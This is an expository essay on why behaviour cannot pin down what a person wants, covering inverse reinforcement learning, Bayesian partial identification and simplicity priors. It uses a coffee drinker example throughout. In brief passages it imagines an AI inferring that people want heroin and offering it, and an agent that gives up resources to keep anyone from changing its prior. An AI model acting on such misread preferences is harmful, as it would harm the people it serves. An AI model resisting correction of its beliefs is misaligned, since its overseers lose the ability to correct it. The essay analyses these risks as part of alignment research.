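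More recently, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the shaping result from finite tables to general spaces of states and actions, including continuous quantities such as position and speed. The reward can also vary freely in situations the agent reaches with probability zero. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that a reward learned in one environment carries over only to environments that leave similar things undetermined. Observing the agent in a second, sufficiently different environment can remove the ambiguity.

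In the headache example, I treated $r_h$ as a fixed table of what the person gets from each drink. The reversal depends on this assumption, which a reader could object to.

 

Suppose we attach rewards to outcomes instead, so that the shaping term depends on the state that follows. The pill then changes tea's reward as well as its consequences, and coffee remains the better choice. Cao and colleagues note that this kind of shaping preserves the optimal policy in every environment. But attaching rewards to outcomes creates a different ambiguity. Before the pill, tea never led to a clear head, so the reward for that combination could be anything. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transition probabilities have changed, the expected reward of an action in the new environment can take any value and still fit the old behaviour.

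### Unknown rationality

All of this assumed a known planner. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption, and the ambiguity becomes much worse. Their Theorem 1 has two parts:

1. For every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R) = \pi$.
2. For every planner $p$ and every policy $\pi$ that $p$ can produce, there is a reward function $R$ such that $p(R) = \pi$.

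To prove the first part, let $p$ be the planner with $p(R) = \pi$ for every reward function $R$. The second part only restates what it means for a planner to be able to produce a policy.

Behaviour therefore does not restrict the reward function and only weakly restricts the planner. In the coffee example, a planner that ignores preferences and has a habit strength of 1.386 can produce only one policy, coffee on 80% of mornings. A long-run rate of 60% would rule out that planner, but every view about which drink the person wants would remain possible.

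The planner in the proof ignores the reward, but requiring it to respond to rewards doesn't help much. A planner could act optimally for every reward function except $R$, the one the agent actually has, and produce $\pi$ when given $R$. It would still fit the observed behaviour. To exclude it, the observer needs a reason to think that people don't plan this way, and can't get one from the person's behaviour. Observing more environments doesn't help either, because what someone does across a thousand environments is still one large policy, to which the theorem applies.

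One might hope to compare rewards directly and leave planners out of it. But the likelihood of a reward is an average over planners:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the probability of the behaviour given an objective is undefined until the observer supplies $P(p)$, a prior over planners. Suppose an observer starts with even odds on whether a person wants coffee or tea, and thinks that people who pursue their preferences are twenty times as common as people who systematically act against them. A record with 80% coffee will then appear to favour "wants coffee" by 20 to 1, but that factor comes entirely from the prior over planners.

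### Reward, attention and defaults in comparison data

Theorem 1 allows any planner whatsoever, so it is natural to ask whether a narrower family would avoid the problem. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies a narrow one, for the kind of data that developers use to train language models. A rater sees two answers and picks the better one. The standard Bradley–Terry model takes the log odds of the choice to equal the difference in reward between the answers. Xing replaces this with

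$$\ell = \eta + \beta\Delta$$

which is the coffee drinker's formula again, with $\beta$ back in its original role. $\Delta$ is the difference in reward that the rater would find on full reflection. $\beta$, which can't be negative, measures how much attention the rater gives to that difference. $\eta$ is a default, such as a tendency to pick whichever answer comes first.

Let $\ell_{ij}$ be the observed log odds of choosing option $i$ over option $j$. Xing shows that an observer can choose the rewards $v$ freely, choose each attention level $\beta_{ij}$ freely as long as it isn't negative, and still match the data exactly by setting each default to

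$$\eta_{ij} = \ell_{ij} - \beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j)$$

The proof is to move the last term to the other side. The default absorbs whatever the rewards fail to explain.

For the coffee drinker, $i$ is coffee, $j$ is tea and $\ell_{ij}$ is 1.386. The formula gives the following defaults.

| Hypothesis | $v_i - v_j$ | $\beta_{ij}$ | $\eta_{ij}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: wants coffee | 1.386 | 1 | 0 |
| H: indifferent, acts from habit | 0 | any | 1.386 |
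| T: wants tea and errs | −1.386 | −1 | 0 |
| T's preference, full attention, strong habit | −1.386 | 1 | 2.773 |
| T's preference, no attention | −1.386 | 0 | 1.386 |

The model excludes T because its $\beta$ is negative, but a preference for tea still fits the behaviour, as the last two rows show. Ruling out people who invert their preferences removes one explanation of how a tea lover could drink this much coffee, but leaves others that are easier to believe.

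Ruling out defaults as well would eliminate both H and the preference for tea, because with $\eta$ at zero and $\beta$ not negative, the more frequent choice has to be the preferred one. The strength of the preference would remain open. For example, W's weak preference of 0.405 fits a rate of 80% if $\beta$ is 3.42.

When raters split evenly between two answers, the result is ambiguous in the same way. The answers may be equally good, or one may contain a serious error that few raters notice. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward. Xing describes the first comparison as hard because the answers are close in quality, and the second as hard because the difference is hidden. Xing argues that the second kind is the dangerous one for AI alignment, since a hurried rater would miss subtle misbehaviour.

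In practice, $\beta$ differs between people. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, so the true difference was known. The estimated $\beta$ ranged sixfold across participants, from 0.45 to 2.70.

Comparisons among several options can sometimes show that reward differences alone do not explain people's choices. If log odds were differences in reward, they would add up to zero around any cycle, such as A against B, B against C and C against A. In 15,001 votes on 32 language models from the website Chatbot Arena, Xing found that the part of the log odds that violates this rule made up 4.2% of the total (in weighted squares), significantly more than the average of 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). The votes can refute the simplest model, but they do not identify the right replacement, because the excess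 could come from uneven attention, from defaults, or from pooling voters and prompts that differ from one another.

### Which ambiguities can reverse the best action

Someone who has to act on an inferred objective mainly needs to know whether the best action differs among the remaining hypotheses. The table assumes that the agent can't affect how long the process lasts and that the reward for each state and action is a fixed number.

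| What behaviour leaves open | Best action in the same environment | Best action in a changed environment |
|---|---|---|
| An added constant | unchanged | unchanged |
| Positive rescaling | unchanged | unchanged |
| Shaping, including the log-policy reward | unchanged | can reverse |
| The planner | can reverse | can reverse |

Shaping is harmless when the aim is to help the coffee drinker with their present routine, but it becomes a problem when the pill arrives. Skalse and colleagues similarly find that, for most of the data sources they study, the ambiguity doesn't matter if the aim is to compute an optimal policy for the environment the data came from.

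An unknown planner causes trouble even if nothing changes, as anyone choosing a present for the original coffee drinker would find.

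## Work out where the posterior settles

Anyone buying a present for the coffee drinker has to act on some view about C, H and T, even though no number of observed breakfasts can distinguish them. A Bayesian observer always has such a view. The observer can calculate, before the first morning, the final probabilities for each rate of coffee drinking that unlimited data might reveal.

### Two kinds of unknown

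Let $\phi$ stand for whatever determines the probability distribution of the data, and $\theta$ for the other things the observer wants to know. (The bias of a coin, which was $\theta$ in Doob's theorem, would be $\phi$ here.) For the coffee drinker, $\phi$ is the rate of coffee, which is 80% under C, H and T and 60% under W, and $\theta$ is the explanation of that rate.

Once we know $\phi$, learning $\theta$ as well would not change the probability of any record $D$, so $p(D \mid \theta,\phi) = p(D \mid \phi)$. Bayes's rule then gives

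$$p(\theta,\phi \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \phi)\,p(\phi)\,p(\theta \mid \phi)}{p(D)} = p(\phi \mid D)\;p(\theta \mid \phi)$$

The first factor on the right is the posterior for $\phi$, which data sharpens in the usual way. The second factor is the observer's prior for $\theta$ given $\phi$. It does not contain $D$, so data never changes it.

Since $\phi$ is identifiable, its posterior concentrates on the true value $\phi_0$ under the usual conditions of the consistency theorems. The posterior for $\theta$ therefore tends to $p(\theta \mid \phi_0)$, the prior conditional on the true $\phi$.

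Moon and Schorfheide (2009), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, trace this insight back at least to Joseph Kadane in 1974 and add a rate of convergence. They assume finitely many parameters and a conditional prior that varies smoothly with $\phi$. The observer can then estimate $\phi$ by maximum likelihood and use the conditional prior at that estimate to approximate the posterior probability of any statement about $\theta$. The approximation error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of observations.

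Consistency theorems still hold in such models, but they apply to groups of hypotheses rather than individual ones. For models of discrete responses, *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) proves that the posterior concentrates around the identified set. Such results are easy to misread in IRL. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduces posterior consistency as a guarantee of learning the true reward function, but then treats reward functions that lead to the same behaviour as equivalent, so the guarantee is only that the posterior will find the right group.

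### Two analysts who agree about every breakfast

Suppose two analysts assign the priors below to the same four hypotheses. The middle columns show their probabilities after they observe coffee on eight of ten mornings, and the "limit" columns show where those probabilities settle if the long-run rate is 80%.

| | Analyst 1, prior | 10 mornings | Limit | Analyst 2, prior | 10 mornings | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
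| C: wants coffee | 0.40 | 0.548 | 0.727 | 0.05 | 0.068 | 0.091 |
| H: indifferent, acts from habit | 0.10 | 0.137 | 0.182 | 0.10 | 0.137 | 0.182 |
| T: wants tea and errs | 0.05 | 0.068 | 0.091 | 0.40 | 0.548 | 0.727 |
| W: weakly wants coffee | 0.45 | 0.247 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.247 | 0 |
| Coffee tomorrow | 71% | 75% | 80% | 71% | 75% | 80% |

To find the limits, we remove W and divide each remaining prior by their sum, 0.55. For Analyst 1, C ends at 0.40/0.55 = 0.727. In every column, C, H and T keep the ratio from that analyst's prior, which is 8 to 2 to 1 for Analyst 1 and 1 to 2 to 8 for Analyst 2.

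These two analysts agree about breakfast from the start, unlike Ruth and Paul, the earlier pair of observers, whose forecasts had to merge. Both analysts give a probability of 0.55 to the 80% rate and 0.45 to the 60% rate, so they would assign the same probability to any record. But the total variation distance between their opinions about the four hypotheses grows from 0.35 to 0.64.

If the true rate is 60%, both analysts settle on W and their disagreement disappears. Each gives this outcome a probability of 0.45, so the distance they expect in the limit is 0.55 × 0.636 + 0.45 × 0 = 0.35, the same as at the start. After any number of mornings, their disagreement is larger for some possible records and smaller for others, but the expected distance is still 0.35.

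Analyst 1 will buy coffee for this person and Analyst 2 will buy tea. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a general limit on such choices. If two possible worlds produce the same distribution of records but call for different actions, any procedure that relies only on the records will fail at least half the time in one of them. As with tests of C against T, the procedure behaves identically in both worlds, so its chances of being right in the two worlds can't add up to more than 1.

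Analyst 1 would put the chance of having bought the worse present at only 9%, which is the limiting probability of T. That figure is coherent, but it comes entirely from the 8 to 2 to 1 ratio in the prior. If T is true, Analyst 1 will buy the worse present every time.

Credible sets behave in the same way. Suppose Analyst 1 reports the smallest set of hypotheses that has a posterior probability of at least 90%. In the limit, this set is C and H, which together have a posterior probability of 90.9%. It always contains the truth if C or H is true, and never does if T is true. Gustafson (2011), in *On the Behaviour of Bayesian Credible Intervals in Partially Identified Models*, shows that for a fixed truth, the chance that a credible interval contains it typically tends to either 0% or 100%. The interval contains the truth at its stated rate only on average over many truths that occur as often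 as the analyst's prior implies.

Failures can be hard to spot, because they are no more likely when the data look surprising. Gustafson proves that the prior probability of failure is the same at every value of $\phi$, whether or not the analyst expected that value. He also simulated a clinical trial in which some patients never take the treatment and others always do, so nobody observes how the first group would fare with it or the second without it. The 95% intervals for the average treatment effect failed only when these two unobserved quantities were extreme in opposite directions, and in many of those failures the treatment effect itself was quite ordinary.

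### Why a posterior can move without learning

Analyst 2's probability that the person wants tea rises from 0.40 to 0.727 because the breakfasts show that the person drinks coffee 80% of the time. Under Analyst 2's prior, people who drink coffee at that rate mostly want tea, and people who drink it at 60% don't. The rise therefore depends on the prior, and doesn't show that the breakfasts on their own are evidence of a taste for tea.

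In general, the posterior for $\theta$ alone is an average of the conditional prior, weighted by the posterior for $\phi$:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \int p(\theta \mid \phi)\,p(\phi \mid D)\,d\phi$$

The marginal distribution of $\theta$ changes from prior to posterior whenever $\theta$ and $\phi$ are dependent in the prior. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, describe the data as uninformative about $\theta$ conditional on $\phi$, but potentially informative about $\theta$ marginally.

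San Martín and González (2010), in *Bayesian identifiability*, want statisticians to warn their readers about this. Their example is a disease survey that uses a test of unknown accuracy. If 30% of people test positive, perhaps 30% have the disease and the test is perfect, or perhaps nobody has it and the test wrongly flags 30% of healthy people. A Bayesian can compute a posterior for the disease's prevalence, and it will shift as results come in, but the survey only provides information about the rate of positive tests.

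The coffee formula shows how much a posterior can seem to learn. Set $\beta$ to 1, so that the log odds of coffee are $\phi = \Delta + \eta$, the sum of preference and habit. Suppose an observer's priors for $\Delta$ and $\eta$ are independent normal distributions with mean zero, and that the prior for $\Delta$ has a standard deviation of 1. Unlimited breakfasts reveal that $\phi = 1.386$. The observer's posterior for $\Delta$ then depends on how strong they thought habits might be:

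| Prior standard deviation of habit | Posterior mean of $\Delta$ | Posterior standard deviation | Probability of preferring tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.25 | 0.32 | 0.004% |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 44% |

All three observers started with a 50% probability that the person prefers tea. Each posterior has moved towards coffee and become narrower, which looks like ordinary learning. The first observer is now almost certain that the person prefers coffee, but only because that observer assumed habits are weak.

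In the middle row, the posterior has nearly stopped narrowing by the hundredth morning, when its standard deviation is about 0.72. All later mornings reduce it only to 0.71. If the quantity were identifiable, the standard deviation would keep falling towards zero, roughly halving each time the record became four times as long. One can also test for the problem directly by changing $p(\theta \mid \phi)$ and checking whether the answer still changes when the record is very long.

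In the middle row, the observer also learns nothing about the difference between preference and habit, $\Delta - \eta$. When the two priors have equal spread, this difference is independent of $\Delta + \eta$, so its posterior is identical to its prior. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, describes the existence of such quantities as a drawback of analysing a model that is not identified.

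The observers' priors for preference and habit were independent, but the posterior for preference still moved. To prevent this, preference would have had to be independent of $\phi$, the sum of preference and habit. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses a prior in which a language model's preferences are independent of its lapses, its tendency to repeat itself and how far ahead it plans. It infers all of these together from the model's decisions in games. Varied games may well separate some of these parameters, but a narrow posterior for the preferences would not be enough to show that they had.

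### Moving in opposite directions

Shared evidence can also push two people's opinions in opposite directions. Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff proved that this cannot happen if the two people are uncertain about a single quantity with finitely many ordered values. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) extends their theorem to several quantities. With two quantities, opinions about both can diverge at once, and more data of the same kind might not bring them back together.

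In Danenberg's example, two people wonder whether the best policy is liberal or conservative on each of two issues, the economy and immigration. One gives "liberal" a probability of 5/8 on each issue and the other gives it 3/8. They then learn that the best policies are either both liberal or both conservative, but not which. The first person's probability for "liberal" rises to 3/4 on each issue and the second person's falls to 1/4.

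Breakfasts can provide evidence of this form. The first issue becomes whether the person wants coffee or tea, and the second becomes whether they pursue their preference or act against it. Someone who wants coffee and pursues it drinks coffee on 80% of mornings, and so does someone who wants tea and acts against it. The other two combinations lead to coffee on 20% of mornings. From a record with 80% coffee, an observer can therefore tell that the two answers match, meaning that the person either wants coffee and pursues it or wants tea and acts against it, but not which. With the priors from Danenberg's example, the first observer becomes more confident that the person wants coffee and pursues it, while the second becomes more confident that they want tea and act against it.

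Danenberg proves that when both questions have two possible answers, learning that the answers match is essentially the only kind of public evidence that can make opinions diverge permanently on both questions. Whether they diverge also depends on the priors. If two observers both start out thinking that people mostly pursue what they want, both will move towards believing that the person wants coffee.

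### Lindley's remark and the replies to it

In 1971, the statistician Dennis Lindley remarked in passing that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach". Kadane replied that identification is a property of the likelihood, so it is the same for Bayesians as for everyone else. *How likelihood and identification went Bayesian*, a history of the two concepts, describes a long debate in which statisticians at first disagreed about whether identification involved the prior, the likelihood or the posterior.

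Lindley was right that a Bayesian can still carry out the analysis. Under maximum likelihood, infinitely many values of $\Delta$ fit equally well, but a Bayesian with a proper prior, meaning one whose probabilities add up to 1, always obtains a proper posterior. Poirier agrees but adds that there is "no Bayesian free lunch". An improper prior, such as one that spreads probability evenly over all real numbers, can lead to an improper posterior. If the observer put such a prior on both preference and habit, the posterior for $\Delta - \eta$ would stay spread over the whole real line however many breakfasts they recorded.

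Kadane's point is about what the data contributes, and here a prior cannot help unless it rules out some hypotheses completely. San Martín and González illustrate this with measurements whose average is $|a|$, the absolute value of an unknown number $a$. The data can determine the size of $a$ but not its sign. A prior makes $a$ identifiable if it gives negative values a probability of exactly zero, but not if it only makes them very unlikely. Likewise, prior odds of a billion to one against T relative to C may be sensible, but they are not a finding about this person.

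Moon and Schorfheide show how the difference affects the intervals that researchers report. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and we know only that habit adds between 0 and 2 to the log odds of coffee. At a rate of 80%, $\Delta$ could then lie anywhere from −0.61 to 1.39. If the conditional prior is uniform over that range, the central 90% credible interval runs from −0.51 to 1.29 in the limit. It excludes values near both ends that fit the data perfectly. A confidence interval must achieve its stated coverage whatever the true value is, so it extends slightly beyond both ends of the range to allow for sampling error. For identifiable quantities in well-behaved models, the two kinds of interval coincide in large samples.

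San Martín and González would stop computing probabilities that come from the prior. In their example with three hypotheses, they recommend merging the two that fit the data equally well. For the coffee drinker, this would merge C, H and T, but someone choosing a present needs to tell them apart. Florens and Simoni consider it legitimate to keep a larger model when the loss from a decision depends on more than the data can identify.

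Statisticians differ on how far to trust the probabilities from a larger model. Gustafson (2011), in *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models*, finds some use in how the posterior weights the values in the identified set. *Estimation Under Ambiguity*, a paper on robust Bayesian methods, instead considers a class of priors because the effect of any one prior does not disappear with more data.

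### Slight uncertainty about how to read the evidence

So far the ties between hypotheses have been exact. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, prove that observers can be almost sure how people's wants lead to their actions and still end up far from agreeing about what people want.

In their basic model, the world is in one of two states, A or B, and two people watch a long series of signals, each of which is either $a$ or $b$. In the standard version, both people know how often $a$ occurs in each state, so its long-run frequency reveals the state. Acemoglu and colleagues assume instead that each person is unsure of these frequencies. Let $f_A(\rho)$ be the density that a person gives to a long-run frequency $\rho$ if the state is A, and $f_B(\rho)$ the density if it is B. With unlimited signals, the person's odds settle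 at

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{f_A(\rho)}{f_B(\rho)}$$

This is the prior conditional on $\phi$ again, with the frequency as $\phi$ and the state as $\theta$.

Here is a version of their example with numbers. Person 1 starts with a probability of 1/3 for state A, and Person 2 with 2/3. Person 1 is 99% sure that the signals match the state 76% of the time, give or take half a percentage point. Person 2 is 99% sure that they match it 74% of the time, with the same margin. Each assigns the remaining 1% to the possibility that the signals are uninformative and any frequency is equally likely.

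If 76% of the signals are $a$, Person 1 becomes more than 99.9% sure of state A. Person 2 did not expect that frequency in either state, concludes that the signals are uninformative, and returns to a prior of 2/3. At 74%, Person 2 becomes nearly certain of A and Person 1 returns to 1/3. At 70%, both return to their priors. They end up at least 1/3 apart whatever the frequency.

Each person is almost certain that they will learn the state and that the other will not. They start out disagreeing by 1/3 and expect to disagree by close to 5/9 in the limit. Reducing the doubt from 1% to one in a million, and narrowing the margins and the gap between 76% and 74% to match, does not help. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for every standard model, some vanishingly small uncertainty of this sort leaves substantial disagreement.

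Some kinds of small doubt do no harm, though. The effect depends on how quickly a person's density falls as the frequency moves away from the expected value. Suppose both people give A and B even odds, Person 1 expects the signals to match the state 80% of the time, and Person 2 expects 60%. The frequency of $a$ turns out to be 80%. Person 2 expected 60% in state A and 40% in state B, so the result is 20 percentage points from the first and 40 from the second. If the tails of Person 2's density fall as the inverse square of the distance, the evidence favours A by only 4 to 1. Shrinking the scale of the doubt leaves that ratio unchanged, so Person 2 ends up 80% confident in A, while Person 1 is nearly certain of it.

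If Person 2 has a normal density with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the evidence favours A by about 400 to 1. Halving the standard deviation raises this to more than ten billion to 1. With thin tails, such as those of the normal and exponential distributions, disagreement vanishes as the doubt shrinks to zero. It persists if the tails are thick, as they are in the Pareto and $t$ distributions.

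Acemoglu and colleagues point out that thick tails arise naturally when people doubt their own models. For example, a normal distribution with an unknown variance becomes a $t$ distribution. But lasting disagreement can be very small. If the two people had expected 76% and 74%, the inverse-square density would have brought Person 2 to 99.8%.

Agreement can also be temporary. Early signals give only a rough idea of the frequency, and both people read them in much the same way, so their opinions converge. As the record grows, they learn the frequency precisely enough for differences between their models to matter, and their opinions can move apart again. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the period of agreement becomes arbitrarily long as the uncertainty shrinks. But in one of their calculations, expected disagreement starts growing rapidly after only about 30 observations, even though both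 people know the frequencies to about three decimal places. So two analysts who agree after a month of breakfasts may disagree after a year.

For the coffee drinker, let the state be the drink the person wants, and let the signals be breakfasts. The uncertain frequencies then correspond to the planner, because they describe how often someone who wants coffee will drink it. This is why more frequent behaviour is not always stronger evidence of a preference. In an example from Acemoglu and colleagues, inspectors who find nuclear residue at three sites suspect a weapons programme, but they would suspect their instruments if they found it everywhere. Similarly, drinking coffee on 80% of mornings suggests that someone likes it, while drinking it every morning, even when ill, might suggest dependence.

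The analogy is loose in some respects. A "state" in the model corresponds to a broad hypothesis such as "wants coffee", which covers many planners, so evidence can change the odds between states. It never changes the odds between C and T, which each specify a planner. The people in the model are also nearly certain that they will learn the truth, whereas our two analysts know from the start that they won't. Uncertainty about human planners is much larger than the model's small uncertainty about signals, so the theorem probably understates the problem for anyone inferring wants. As in the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, the two people in the model come to agree about future signals.

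### Invisible angels

Scientific theories can also be impossible to distinguish by evidence, but this rarely bothers anyone. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Stuart Armstrong invents a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. The two theories make the same predictions, so their relative probability will never change. That probability also doesn't matter in practice, because an engineer could use either theory to put a satellite into orbit.

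Two accounts of what a person wants can be tied in the same way. But Armstrong points out that if someone programs an AI to maximise the preferences it infers, the two accounts can lead to vastly different results.

A reader of the post illustrates the contrast with heroin. Most people don't take heroin, and an AI might infer that they don't want it. It might instead infer that they do want it and avoid it by mistake, since people who try heroin often behave as though they want more. With a suitable planner, either account fits everything that people currently do, but an AI acting on the second would offer them heroin.

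Another comment on the post describes a hypothetical agent whose goals depend on whether angels exist. No observation could change its opinion on that question, so it would act on its prior. It would also give up resources to prevent anyone from altering that prior, even though the change would not affect any prediction.

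## Check which explanation a simplicity prior prefers

An observer who has to act on a prior may want one that does not depend on personal opinion. A simplicity prior, which halves a decomposition's weight for each extra bit in its shortest description, seems like a good candidate. Under "no free lunch" theorems, no method beats any other without assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that people usually get around these theorems by adding a simplicity prior.

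For the coffee drinker, such a prior does very little to settle which explanation is right. C (wants coffee) sets $\Delta$ to 1.386, $\beta$ to 1 and $\eta$ to 0. H (indifferent, acts from habit) sets $\eta$ to 1.386 and can set the other two to 0. Each description has one four-digit number and two single-digit ones, so C and H get about the same weight. T (wants tea and errs) uses C's numbers with two minus signs. If each minus sign takes eight bits, the prior favours C over T by $2^{16}$, or 65,536 to 1. If the format stores a sign with every number, C and T get equal weight.

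A person's whole behaviour is far more complicated than that policy, which was a single number. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that for behaviour this complicated, a simplicity prior favours explanations that nobody would accept. They prove part of the argument and conjecture the rest.

### Three degenerate decompositions

Armstrong and Mindermann consider policies that prescribe one definite action in each situation. Take someone who drinks coffee on weekdays and tea at weekends, and call this policy $\pi$. Three degenerate decompositions fit it:

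| Decomposition | Planner | Reward function | What the person wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(p_\pi, 0)$ | follows $\pi$ whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | nothing |
| $(p_g, R_\pi)$ | takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action $\pi$ prescribes, 0 for others | to do exactly what they do |
| $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ | takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action $\pi$ prescribes, 0 for others | to do anything else |

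On a Monday, $R_\pi$ gives coffee 1 and tea 0, so the greedy planner $p_g$ chooses coffee. Under $-R_\pi$, coffee is worth −1 and tea 0, so the anti-greedy planner also chooses coffee, because it is the worse option. The negative of any planner $p$ is defined by $-p(R) = p(-R)$, so negating both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged.

Hypothesis H is a decomposition of the first kind, and $R_\pi$ is similar to the log-policy reward, since both treat what an agent does as what it wants. An assistant that accepted $(p_\pi, 0)$ would have no reason to do anything for this person. If it took the person's reward to be $R_\pi$, it would serve coffee every weekday forever, and if it took the reward to be $-R_\pi$, it would hide the coffee on weekdays and the tea at weekends.

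### Six operations and a constant

Anyone who has a decomposition that fits $\pi$ can turn it into the degenerate ones with a few simple operations:

- $f_1$ pairs a planner with zero reward: $p \mapsto (p, 0)$.
- $f_2$ pairs a reward function with the greedy planner: $R \mapsto (p_g, R)$.
- $f_3$ applies a planner to a reward function: $(p, R) \mapsto p(R)$.
- $f_4$ negates both parts: $(p, R) \mapsto (-p, -R)$.
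- $f_5$ turns a policy into the planner that always follows it: $\pi \mapsto p_\pi$.
- $f_6$ turns a policy into the reward for following it: $\pi \mapsto R_\pi$.

To build $(p_\pi, 0)$, apply the planner to the reward to get the policy, make the planner that always follows that policy, and attach zero reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call this chain $F_1$ and define three others:

$$F_1 = f_1 \circ f_5 \circ f_3, \quad F_2 = f_2 \circ f_6 \circ f_3, \quad F_3 = f_4 \circ f_2 \circ f_6 \circ f_3, \quad F_4 = f_4$$

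$F_2$ produces $(p_g, R_\pi)$ and $F_3$ produces $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$, while $F_4$ negates whatever decomposition it receives.

How much these operations add to the length of a program depends on the language. Write $K_L(p,R)$ for the length of the shortest program for a decomposition in language $L$. A language is $c$-reasonable if

$$K_L(F_i(p,R)) - K_L(p,R) \le c$$

for every decomposition $(p,R)$ and each of the four chains. Most programming languages can express the operations briefly. The greedy planner, for instance, needs little more than a loop over the available actions that remembers the best one so far.

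Armstrong and Mindermann don't give a value for $c$. They call a language reasonable if it is $c$-reasonable for a $c$ that seems intuitively low enough. A reviewer of their submitted version had asked for an upper bound on the constants, arguing that the result weakens exponentially as they grow.

### The two proofs

Proposition 7 states that in a $c$-reasonable language, all three degenerate decompositions are within $c$ bits of the shortest decomposition that fits the policy.

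To prove it, let $(p^*, R^*)$ be the shortest decomposition that fits $\pi$, with length $K_{\min}$. Since $p^*(R^*) = \pi$, applying $F_1$ to it gives $(p_\pi, 0)$. By the definition of $c$, this adds at most $c$ bits, so

$$K_{\min} \le K_L(p_\pi, 0) \le K_{\min} + c$$

The lower bound holds because $(p_\pi, 0)$ also fits $\pi$, and no pair that fits $\pi$ is shorter than $K_{\min}$. Applying $F_2$ and $F_3$ to $(p^*, R^*)$ gives the same bounds for the other two.

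By Proposition 8, if $(p, R)$ fits $\pi$, then so does $(-p, -R)$, because $-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$. The lengths of the two pairs differ by at most $c$ bits, because $F_4$ turns either pair into the other.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that complexity fails to distinguish a reasonable reward function from its negative, which is too strong unless $c$ is very small. A difference of $c$ bits allows odds of up to $2^c$ to 1, so $c = 1$ guarantees that the prior favours neither side by more than 2 to 1, but $c = 20$ allows odds of about a million to one. Negating both parts is probably the shortest of the four chains, so the true difference may be much less than $c$. Even so, the coffee drinker's two minus signs take 16 bits in one format and none in another. The proposition also doesn't show which of the two explanations is shorter. A language with a short command for "find the minimum" would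 make a planner that avoids reward about as easy to describe as one that pursues it, though in most languages the one that pursues reward might be easier.

### How much rests on the conjecture

Neither proposition gives the length of the sensible decomposition, the one people would endorse as an account of what this person wants and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible decomposition is not close to the minimum length (Conjecture 9). They present the conjecture as informal and say their arguments for it are mostly qualitative, partly because a formal definition of "sensible" would nearly solve the whole problem.

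Some invented numbers show how much depends on the conjecture. Suppose the shortest route to someone's policy takes 1,000 bits and $c$ is 20. Proposition 7 then puts each degenerate decomposition somewhere between 1,000 and 1,020 bits. The table takes one at 1,020 and varies the length of the sensible decomposition:

| Sensible decomposition (bits) | Degenerate decomposition (bits) | Which is favoured | By a factor of |
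|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,020 | sensible | $2^{20}$, about a million |
| 1,010 | 1,020 | sensible | $2^{10}$, about a thousand |
| 1,020 | 1,020 | neither | 1 |
| 1,040 | 1,020 | degenerate | $2^{20}$, about a million |
| 1,200 | 1,020 | degenerate | $2^{180}$, about $1.5 \times 10^{54}$ |

Every row is consistent with Propositions 7 and 8. In the first row, the sensible decomposition is also the shortest way to specify the policy, so a simplicity prior works well. In the last row, the prior is useless for learning what the person wants.

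Data won't change any of these odds. If it could, it would make up a deficit of 180 bits in less than four years at the rate that separated C from W (weakly wants coffee), which was 0.132 bits a morning.

### Three arguments for the conjecture

A rule about description lengths makes it easier to see what the conjecture needs. Let $x^*$ be the shortest program that outputs $x$. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the length of the shortest program for two objects together as

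$$K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y \mid x^*)$$

up to a constant, where the last term is the number of extra bits needed to produce $y$ from $x^*$. Let $x$ be the policy and $y$ a decomposition of it. A program for the decomposition can also produce the policy at little extra cost, by applying the planner to the reward. So, up to a small constant,

$$K(p,R) = K(\pi) + K(p,R \mid \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every decomposition of $\pi$. Conjecture 9 is therefore about the second term, the number of extra bits needed to pick out a sensible decomposition once we have the shortest program for the policy. In the last row of the table, this number is 200.

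Armstrong and Mindermann first argue that human irrationality is more complicated than it seems. In the experiment where the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay, the effect appeared stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the participants would have to give the size of the effect for each product and person. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people do easily can be very hard to specify for a machine.

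This makes both a sensible decomposition and the policy long. Any program for the policy has to reproduce how far the digits shift someone's bid for chocolate, because that shift is part of their behaviour. Only the judgement that the shift is a mistake rather than a strange taste could require extra bits.

The second argument is more relevant because it concerns choices that remain open when the policy is known. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Even within one culture, people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles. Some participants changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. The order of survey questions can also change how people describe their own values. A decomposition therefore contains information about whoever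 made it, including their culture and perhaps how they were asked.

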